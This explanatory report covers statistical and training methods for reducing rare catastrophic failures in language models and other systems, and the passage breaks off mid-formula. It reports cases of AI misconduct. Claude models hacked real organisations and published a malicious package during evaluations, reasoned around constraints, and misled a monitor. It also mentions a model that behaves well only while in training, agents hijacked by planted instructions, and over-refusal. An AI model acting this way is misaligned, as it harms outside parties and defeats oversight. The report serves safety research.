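# Training on rare catastrophic failures when almost all cases are benign

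## Why rare catastrophes barely register in ordinary training

The usual methods of training machine-learning systems improve their average performance on a set of examples. These methods work badly when almost every case is *benign*, meaning that nothing harmful happens, and a tiny share end in *failure*, a harmful outcome that the training ought to prevent. A *catastrophe* is a failure too severe to accept even once. For example, a chatbot can handle a million conversations well and then, in the next one, give somebody working instructions for a poison gas. The methods for dealing with such cases come from statistics, reinforcement learning, the safety testing of self-driving cars and other fields. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

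The *failure rate* is the probability that a case drawn from deployment ends in a failure. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (cited in Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day. Testing before release would almost certainly miss a failure this rare. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), and a thousand queries have about a 0.1% chance of producing even one such failure. Training is harder still, because the failure has to appear often enough to change the model.

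### How a language model learns from one case

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and, token by token, to every possible reply. A rule that assigns probabilities to outputs in this way is called a *policy*. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower a *loss*, which measures how badly the model did on an example. The *gradient* of the loss measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. At each step, the training program averages the gradient over a *batch* of examples and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

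Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they supply prompts with good replies, and the loss on each pair is $-\ln p(y|x)$, where $p(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training raises the expected score. When the score comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's preferences between replies, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

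The simplest reinforcement learning rule, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) use in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, moves the parameters along the average of

$$(r - b)\,\nabla \log p(y|x)$$

over replies that the model samples. Here $r$ is the reply's score and $b$ is a baseline, often the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. Replies that beat the baseline become more probable and the rest less so. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists PPO, RLOO and GRPO as examples of the algorithms in common use, and all three elaborate on this rule. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the model it started from. Without it, the policy tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model or to collapse into repetitive text.

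### Dilution

If one case in a million is a failure and each batch contains 512 cases, a failure appears about once in 1,950 batches. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 batches has a 60% chance of containing none. When a failure does appear, it is only one of 512 terms in an average, and nearly 2,000 batches pass on average before the next one.

Benign cases add noise to the gradient. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, divide training data into normal cases, whose gradients average out to zero, and critical cases, which provide all the useful signal. One can estimate the gradient by averaging over all cases as they are, or by first setting the gradients of normal cases to zero. Both estimates are correct on average. But if individual gradients are about as large in normal cases as in critical ones, the first estimate has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the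 second, where $\rho$ is the share of critical cases. If one case in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng think the assumption about gradient size is most plausible early in training, so the factor may well be smaller for a language model late in fine-tuning. They also warn that critical cases include more than crashes. A driving system needs to train on near misses too, because those are the cases where good behaviour was rewarded.

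Reinforcement learning of the kind described above has a further problem because it is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on outputs that the current model produces. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a bad reply loses probability directly only when the model samples it. Otherwise it loses probability only indirectly, either because other replies gain some (the total must stay at one) or because training makes a similar reply less likely and the effect generalises. So the correction weakens as the model improves and samples bad replies less often.

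A one-parameter sketch shows how fast the training signal weakens as failures become rarer. Suppose the model fails with probability $p$, each failure adds a loss of $c$, and training adjusts only the log-odds of failing. For small $p$, the expected gradient is about $cp$, and a step of a given size in the log-odds changes $p$ by an amount proportional to $p$. The failure rate therefore falls at about $cp^2$ per unit of training, and halving it takes about $1/(cp)$ units. With $c = 1$, going from one in a hundred to one in two hundred takes 100 units, while going from one in a million to one in two million takes a million. Real models share parameters between situations and will often do better, but the sketch also leaves out sampling noise, which makes things worse.

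Zhao and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in a toy experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", let it write at most two tokens, and counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. Because outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. A variant that deliberately sampled bad outputs to make them less likely kept reducing the probability and ended much lower. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so it would not have revealed this difference.

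Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the expected gradient for a given prompt is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own replies to that prompt (the constant depends on the model and the length of the reply). If nearly all the replies score the same, the model learns almost nothing from the prompt, whether that score is good or bad. The result also holds for PPO. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't fix the problem, because they rescale the whole batch and leave each prompt's share of it unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the gradient depends on a supplied reply rather than on replies the model samples.

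### Why a huge penalty does not fix it

In the sketch above, the time to halve the failure rate was $1/(cp)$. If failures are a million times too rare, multiplying the penalty for each one by a million therefore gives an expected gradient of the right size. But training uses only an estimate of that gradient from samples.

Suppose a failure has a loss of one million and occurs with probability one in a million, while every benign case has a loss of zero. The expected loss per case is 1. The variance is about $(10^6)^2 \times 10^{-6} = 10^6$, so a single case has a standard deviation of 1,000. The standard error of an average over $n$ cases is $1000/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 million cases, or about 195,000 batches of 512. The average over a single batch is exactly zero 99.95% of the time and about 1,950 or more otherwise, so it is never close to the true value of 1.

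Changing the penalty for a catastrophe doesn't reduce the relative error in estimating its expected penalty. With $n$ sampled cases and a catastrophe probability of $p$, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, which doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. A larger penalty makes the rare updates larger but no more frequent.

Many training set-ups also shrink the penalty before it reaches the model. The original form of GRPO scores a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one reply in eight is a failure and the other seven score alike, the failing reply scores about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, whether the penalty was ten or ten million. Older game-playing systems often clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so no single penalty could be larger than one.

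*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested large penalties on agents playing Atari games. It classed certain events as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the largest total score possible in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the rate appeared to settle at a low level above zero. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. An agent that always took its top-ranked action still attempted about 0.08 catastrophes per episode while it was learning, but none after the researchers switched learning off. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

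Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found the same relapse in agents that learn from a store of recent experience. Once the catastrophic episodes drop out of the store, the agent no longer trains on anything that discourages it from repeating them. These agents were small networks learning games from scratch. A language model in a short fine-tuning run, held near its starting point by a KL penalty, may forget less, though neither study shows how much less. But the mechanism doesn't depend on Atari, because a policy that avoids failures stops generating the data that taught it to avoid them.

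### Sampling failures on purpose

If failures are too rare under the natural distribution, one can sample from another distribution that produces more of them and then correct for having done so. Call the natural distribution $p$ and the substitute, the *proposal distribution*, $q$. For any quantity $f$,

$$E_p[f] = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = E_q\!\left[\frac{p}{q}\,f\right].$$

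This is the importance sampling identity, and the ratio $p/q$ is the *importance weight*. The quantity $f$ can be a cost, which gives an estimate of risk, or a gradient, which gives a training step.

Return to the failure that costs one million, and suppose a proposal distribution makes it happen one time in ten.

| Case | Probability under p | Probability under q | Weight p/q | Cost | Weight × cost |
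|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Benign | 0.999999 | 0.9 | about 1.11 | 0 | 0 |

The average under $q$ is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, the correct expected cost. The variance is now $0.1 \times 10^2 - 1 = 9$, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 900 samples, compared with 100 million under plain sampling.

The proposal distribution $q$ must give some probability to every failure that $p$ can produce. Suppose the one-in-a-million rate comes from two *failure modes* (groups of failures that share a cause), each responsible for half of it, and $q$ produces only one of them. The estimate then converges on half the true rate with a small standard error, and nothing in the samples reveals that the other mode is missing. Giving the second mode a tiny probability hardly helps. If $q$ produces it once in a billion samples, the identity holds exactly,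 but the estimate will still be half the true rate in any experiment of practical size.

Liu and colleagues measured how a gap in coverage affects estimates, using a small model trained on children's stories and two methods that learn a proposal distribution for toxic continuations. Under the definition of "toxic" that the methods had been tuned to, the estimates were within 8% of a reference value from brute-force sampling. The researchers then loosened the definition, so that more stories counted, and reused the same samples. At the loosest setting, both methods' estimates were about 60% too low. Definitions of harm do change after the fact, so a proposal distribution built around an earlier definition can miss failures in the same way.

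### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can come about in very different ways. Perhaps one prompt in a million always produces a failure. Or perhaps every prompt does, once in a million replies. In general the failure rate is

$$\sum_x D(x)\,p(\text{failure} \mid x),$$

where $D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ arrives. Jones and colleagues call the second factor the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

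Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that always output the most probable token. Each input either triggers the behaviour or doesn't, so the behaviour is rare only because the inputs that trigger it are rare, and the task is to estimate how often they come up. Plain sampling can't measure probabilities this small, because a sample containing no failures looks the same whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. They argue that behaviour too rare to appear in training still matters because deployment may involve many more inputs, and because the mix of inputs can shift, especially when someone is searching for ones that trigger the behaviour.

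A model's most likely reply to a request is often harmless even though some of its other possible replies are harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safety training). Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the figures were 0.3% and about 18%. A user who repeatedly presses "regenerate" samples from the same distribution, and so could also get a harmful answer.

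Rare outputs and rare inputs need different handling. If the failure is a rare output, a developer who has the prompt can sample it repeatedly until the failure appears. Resampling ordinary prompts won't help when the inputs are rare, so someone has to find the bad input through *adversarial training* (searching for inputs that make the model fail and then training on them). Finding it may not be enough for reinforcement learning. On a prompt where the model always fails, every reply gets the same bad score, so the differences from the baseline are all zero and, by Razin and colleagues' theorem, the gradient vanishes. A few supervised examples of the right reply can restart learning.

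Daniel Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at the safety research group Redwood Research, drew a related distinction in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He was concerned about a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Such a model might misbehave only on inputs that clearly show training is over, or it might fail at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to fail eventually in deployment.

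### Catastrophes and the value of a judge

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a setting called learning with catastrophes, in which training need not wait for failures to occur. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle is also available to decide whether a transcript is catastrophic. This report calls such an oracle a *judge*, meaning a person or classifier that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure.

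The judge can assess any transcript, including a hypothetical one. Training on catastrophes can therefore begin before the agent has any contact with the real world, and the supply of failures no longer depends on how often the agent fails. The judge should mark a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. Once the agent is acting in the real world, it has no time to consult the judge.

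In the online version, the learner acts while it learns, and a single catastrophic transcript from the real world means immediate failure. A method is judged by its probability of a catastrophe and its total reward if none occurs. In the batch version, the learner first receives a large number of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. It is then judged by its performance and its probability of catastrophe after training. Most fine-tuning of language models before release looks like the batch version.

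With unlimited access to the judge, the problem is solvable in principle. Developers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds no more. Christiano himself objected that the search takes exponential time.

He also assumed that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. That is a strong assumption if the judge looks only at outcomes, because a hostile enough environment can produce a terrible outcome no matter how the agent acts. It is much easier to accept if the judge assesses the agent's decisions. A powerful system may also do harm that looks innocent to a human judge. Christiano's answer was that the judge would then have to be people working with AI assistance who, with that help, are more capable than the system in training.

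Whether this machinery is necessary depends on the stakes. In a later essay, *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then train on whatever cases arise. If the inputs change, the model does badly until it is retrained, but the total damage stays small. More formally, the aim is to come within about $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ of the utility that an aligned model would achieve over $T$ decisions, where $\rho$ here is the most utility that one decision can lose and $k$ is the number of decisions made before new data can influence the model. Since this gap grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The guarantee is useful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake, because a model that can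 lose everything in one decision could do so and still meet the target.

Christiano notes that low-stakes situations can still be unsafe, since things can also deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Distinguishing low stakes from high stakes separates the problem of giving the model a good training signal from the problem of making sure it never fails badly even once. Ziegler explains that the second problem would remain even if the first were completely solved, mainly because a perfect judge may need many people or many runs of an AI system for each decision. That is practical in training but not for every decision in deployment, so the deployed model has to be right without the judge.

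A failure rate of one in a million messages may be good enough for an ordinary lapse such as a rude reply, and retraining can deal with the complaints. For a catastrophe, the acceptable rate depends on the volume of use. At 2.5 billion messages a day, keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a year below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 90 trillion messages.

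## Count the failures you have and check how they were labelled

Before choosing a training method, a developer needs to know how many failures are on record and how far to trust the labels. There are four possible situations:

- Many failures on record, say hundreds, spread over several failure modes. The developer can train on them directly, for instance by giving them more weight, and still hold some back for testing.
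- A handful on record. Training hard on four or five transcripts may only teach the model to recognise those transcripts. They are more useful as starting points for finding or simulating others like them.
- None on record, but a search could find some and a judge would recognise them. If the worry is that a chatbot will explain how to make nerve gas, the developer can pay people to try to get it to.
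- None on record, and none that anyone could find or recognise. Perhaps nobody can reproduce the conditions before deployment, or the failure looks harmless to every available judge. Training then has to do without a single known failure.

It is best to count each failure mode separately. Five hundred transcripts of the same bad medical advice are plenty for correcting that advice, but they may not help prevent a model from telling someone how to make nerve gas. An empty record is also weak evidence that no failures occurred if nobody has read the logs.

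### What a count of zero allows

Suppose a developer tests $n$ independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

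After a clean test of 10,000 cases, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million clean cases. Lowering it to one in 90 trillion, as a catastrophe might require, would take about 300 years of ChatGPT's current traffic.

The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire when later decisions rely on them, and recommend starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything already known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example,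 if 10,000 cases contain none of ten failure modes, adding the ten separate bounds gives 3 in 1,000, although the bound on the combined rate of all ten is still 3 in 10,000. However, there may be very little prior knowledge about a new model.

### Small counts

When failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the 95% limits for the expected count, which is the average number of failures over many repetitions of the same test.

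| Failures observed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 10.24 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 |

Four failures in a million cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.1 to 10.2 per million. (The upper limit for zero is 3.69 here, and not 3, because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

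These calculations assume that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as deployment. Tests of language models often break the first assumption. Suppose a developer samples 100 replies to each of 100 prompts and sees no failures. If each prompt either always triggers the failure or never does, the test amounts to 100 trials, and the bound is 3% rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give. Similarly, four failures from one prompt template may amount to only one independent failure.

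### When most of the flags are wrong

Nobody can read a hundred million transcripts, so most labels come from an automated judge. Suppose 1 in 100,000 transcripts is a failure, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 benign transcripts. In a hundred million transcripts, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 failures and about 100,000 benign transcripts, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

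The share of flags that are right is the judge's *precision*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the failure rate, $r$ is the judge's *recall* (the share of failures it catches) and $f$ is its false-positive rate (the share of benign cases it flags). The effect is familiar from medicine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that catches 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

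Published precision figures can be badly misleading, because test sets contain far more failures than deployment does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for AI agents that an attacker has diverted by planting instructions in the material they read. In the evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors would rank a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% on data in which 87% of the runs had failed, and notes that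 most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a classifier that sorts AI incidents into categories of security risk had a precision of 93% in its best category and 13% in its worst.

For rare failures, the judge's false-positive rate matters much more than its recall. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain why, drawing on a system that Pinterest uses to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. The rate that a judge reports is

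$$m = r\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

In the example above, $m$ is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. Even if training eliminated every real failure, the reported rate would fall by less than 1%.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives $\pi = (m - f)/(r - f)$, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction. It works well when failures are not much rarer than false flags. In this example, it is too sensitive to errors in $f$ to be useful. An estimate of $f$ that is 1% too low doubles the answer, and one that is 1% too high makes it negative. Estimating $f$ to within 1% would take about 10,000 confirmed false flags, so humans would have to label about ten million benign cases. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a large set of judge-labelled cases with a small random sample that also has ground-truth labels. But when only 1 in 100,000 cases is a failure, a random sample of 1,000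 has only a 1% chance of containing one, so it provides almost no information about the judge's recall.

### What the wrong labels would teach, and how to repair them

Suppose the developer gives every flagged case a thousand times its normal weight and trains the model to refuse. More than 99% of the extra weight would go to benign cases. The errors wouldn't cancel out, because judges tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake. Dobi and colleagues report that experts who review false positives typically find borderline material close to the policy line. For a chatbot, that might mean a nurse asking about lethal doses or a student asking how nerve agents work. The model would learn to turn these people away, which is *over-refusal* (declining harmless requests because of safety training). The 100 failures that the judge missed would stay in the data as examples of good behaviour.

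Reviewing the flags in stages fixes much of this. Suppose a slower, more careful judge rereads the 100,900 flagged cases, keeping 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false flags. That leaves 810 failures and about 1,000 benign cases, few enough for people to read. The cases these reviewers reject can also be used to correct the judge and to teach the model which alarming-looking requests it should answer. The arithmetic assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes. Two language models with similar training may well misjudge the same transcripts, in which case more false flags would reach the human reviewers and the second judge might discard more real failures.

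Even if everything goes to plan, the two judges miss 190 of the 1,000 failures. Rereading the flagged cases can recover the 90 that the second judge rejected, but not the 100 that the first judge never flagged. Only about one in a million unflagged cases is a failure, so random checks won't find those 100. Pinterest's system samples content in proportion to its views and a risk score, with a small minimum so that anything can be selected. It corrects for the uneven sampling with importance weights, but a failure with a low risk score will almost never appear in the sample.

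### Severity scores and near misses

A yes-or-no label discards a lot of information. A judge could instead score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much harm the model did or risked. This helps reinforcement learning in particular, because even when every reply to a prompt would pass, the scores can separate a careful reply from a reckless one that happened to do no harm. Averaging the scores can mislead, though, because ten transcripts that score 1 are not as bad as one that scores 10. A model rewarded for lowering its average score could improve just by becoming more polite about minor matters.

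Industries with few accidents have long faced a similar shortage of examples. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations cope. One is to examine the few events they have in much more detail and from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience, partly by studying events that almost happened. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies do this systematically by analysing *accident precursors*, events that contain part of the sequence leading to an accident.

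The reasoning behind precursor analysis is that

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{near miss}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{near miss}),$$

provided that every catastrophe passes through the near-miss stage. If one case in 10,000 is a near miss and one near miss in 100 turns into a catastrophe, a million cases will contain about 100 near misses and one catastrophe. Training on near misses then gives the model a hundred times as many examples.

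Using near misses works only if they share causes with catastrophes, as they sometimes plainly do. According to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, TWA Flight 514 crashed, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilot misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic control. Another airline had already warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told anyone else.

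In other cases the connection is weak. According to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. AOPA gives a rate of about one fatal accident per 4.5 million departures, so there are roughly three million flights with such an error for each fatal accident. We can't learn much about what causes crashes from most of those errors. AIHA, a professional association for workplace health and safety, notes that it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a near miss was a warning or a false alarm, even after an accident. Hindsight makes some near misses look like obvious warnings, and a long run of near misses can persuade people either that an accident is overdue or that one will never happen.

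Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that organisations find them harder to learn from than obvious failures. Training by outcomes has an extreme version of this problem, because a run that escaped disaster by luck gets the same reward as a safe one. The judge must therefore separate lucky escapes from good recoveries. For example, training should reinforce a driving system's braking when it brakes in time, but treat the run as a failure if the system runs a red light and the junction happens to be empty.

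### A real case: Claude and the open internet

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involved hacking into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

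Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and found the three incidents in six of them. Four of those six runs were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company, so counting incidents is safer than counting runs. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. That interval is too narrow, because all three incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner.

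The rate is also out of date. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. The rate can't be updated to include it because the size of that set is unpublished. The most useful denominator, the number of runs in which the internet connection was actually open, is also unpublished. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents amount to one in 120 million transcripts, which is useless as a failure rate because many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. The count also depends on which incidents are included. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, not among the four, in tests where the UK AI Security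 Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

These failures were rare mainly because the conditions for them were rare. When Anthropic built simulated exercises with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rate under such conditions is probably lower, but it is clearly far above one in 47,000.

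The labels also changed. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. The new label shifts the likely remedy from fixing the test environment to changing the training.

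One model's apparent good behaviour was also partly luck. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and the July report described this as encouraging. When the investigators replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

An automated judge had trouble with the same transcripts. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. But for the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Developers relabelling old transcripts would benefit from running the judge both with and without the reasoning.

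Anthropic has four severe incidents, and it also searched training runs for a milder failure, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Late in training, this happened in 2.0% of episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.5% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But in the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often, in 82% of runs compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two models trained on different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the mismatch, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild failure relates to the severe one. Until someone shows that they share a cause, a drop in the mild failure is weak evidence that the severe one has become rarer.

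## Give the recorded failures more weight

The simplest way to use failures with trustworthy labels is to give each one more weight in training. A classifier, such as a judge, can be trained on the failure as it is, with the label "failure". For a chatbot, someone first has to replace the harmful reply with a good one, because supervised fine-tuning on the original transcript would make the harmful reply more likely. The corrected example then gets the extra weight.

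### Weights, copies and deletions

*Cost-sensitive training* multiplies the loss on each case by a weight:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$ and $w_i$ might be 1 for a benign case and 1,000 for a failure. *Oversampling* leaves the loss alone and puts 1,000 copies of every failure into the training data. *Subsampling* keeps every failure but only a random one in 1,000 of the benign cases.

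If a million cases include 100 failures, the failures start with 0.01% of the total weight. Giving each failure a weight of 1,000 raises their share to 100,000 out of 1,099,900, or about 9%. Oversampling the failures or subsampling the benign cases by the same factor produces the same share. So for any given model, the expected parameter updates from all three methods have the same direction and differ only in size, which the developer can adjust through the learning rate.

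The noise in the updates is very different, though. With cost-sensitive training and random batches of 512, about 95% of batches contain no failures, so the updates are erratic in the same way as with a huge penalty. Oversampling makes them much steadier by putting about 47 failures in every batch. Subsampling does the same and takes little compute, but it leaves only about 1,000 benign cases. Over 1,000 batches, either method would repeat each failure about 465 times. Subsampling would repeat each benign case about as often, whereas with oversampling most benign cases would appear once or not at all.

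Weighting also makes averages noisier, because a few cases come to dominate them. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted cases whose average would be just as noisy, if individual cases all vary by about the same amount. For the million cases with 100 failures, it falls quickly as the weight rises.

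| Weight per failure | Failures' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1% | about 510,000 |
| 1,000 | 9% | about 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | about 400 |
| 100,000 | 91% | about 120 |

At very large weights, the effective sample size approaches 100, the number of failures. One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes this as a way to get more stable estimates in exchange for some bias. The square root of a weight of 1,000 is about 32, which gives an effective sample size of about 915,000, but the failures then have only 0.3% of the total weight.

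The weight also determines how cautious the model should become. Suppose a request has a probability $p$ of leading to a failure, and a failure counts $w$ times as much as refusing a harmless request. Refusing is then the better choice whenever $wp > 1-p$, or $p > 1/(1+w)$. With a weight of 1,000, the model should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of leading to a failure, even if it refuses nearly 1,000 harmless requests to prevent one failure. A weight that high might be reasonable if the failure is helping someone make nerve gas, but it would be absurd if the failure is a rude reply.

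### Most of the benign data adds little

Political scientists had a similar problem with wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a data set with 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. The usual tool for such data is *logistic regression*, which models the probability $p$ of an event as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x.$$

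Here $x$ is a set of features, the slopes $\beta$ measure how each feature changes the risk, and the intercept $\alpha$ sets the overall level.

Each case adds information about these parameters in proportion to $p(1-p)$. A case with a predicted risk of 10% contributes 0.09, about 900 times as much as a case with a predicted risk of one in 10,000. If the model has any predictive power, events tend to occur where the predicted risk is higher, so they are more informative than non-events. King and Zeng therefore recommend collecting every event and a random sample of non-events. If collecting non-events takes time or money, it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five per event.

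In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) proved that when events are very rare, the error in the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of events, however many non-events there are. In one set of simulations, the data grew from 1,000 cases to a million while the expected number of events grew only from 20 to 160. The squared error in the slope fell about ninefold, roughly in line with the eightfold increase in events.

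Wang also showed that dropping non-events barely reduces accuracy as long as they still far outnumber the events. In a simulation with 100,000 cases and about 400 events, keeping a tenth of the non-events (about 25 per event) was nearly as good as keeping them all, but keeping only about one per event noticeably increased the error. For a developer who already has the benign transcripts, 25 per failure is a safer guide than King and Zeng's two to five, which takes into account the cost of collecting more.

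Dropping non-events makes events look more common than they are. The slopes still come out right, but the intercept is too high. King and Zeng give the correction

$$\hat\alpha_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\alpha - \ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right],$$

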